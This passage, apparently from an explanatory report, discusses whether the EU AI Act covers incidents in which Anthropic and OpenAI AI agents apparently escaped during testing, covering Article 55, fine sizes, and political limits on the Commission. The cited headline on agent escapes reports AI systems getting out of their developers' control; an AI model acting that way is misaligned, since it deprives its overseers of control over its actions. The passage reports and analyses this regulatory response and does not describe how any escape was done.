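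Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and development before a product goes on the market, and the agents were being tested. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* cites Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers that arise in development, and to report serious incidents. The Commission has the better argument if the model was already on sale in Europe, but its case is weaker if no European customer could yet use the model.

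Anthropic and OpenAI had replied to the Commission's requests for information by 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By then the Commission had not fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers.

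The maximum fine for Anthropic would be 3 per cent of its revenue in the year before the decision. Based on 2025 revenue, that is about $138 million. A decision in 2027 would use 2026 revenue, which reached $33.2 billion in nine months, so the maximum would be at least $1 billion. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a separate law on digital markets. Trump has accused the EU of using such laws to target American firms, so a fine over AI could bring retaliation.

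Ordering a model off the market would be harder still, because European hospitals and power companies would lose the same kind of tool that their governments urged Washington to restore in June. The order would at least follow a published statute, and the company could challenge it in the EU's courts. Anthropic had much less legal guidance when it received the Commerce Department's letter.

The European Commission's 27 members decide collectively, and they have few officials of their own whom they could use AI to supervise. Most of the new power from AI goes to national governments, which kept military and national security uses outside the EU's AI Act. The Commission could order Mistral to make a model safer, but it has no say in how the French army uses that model.
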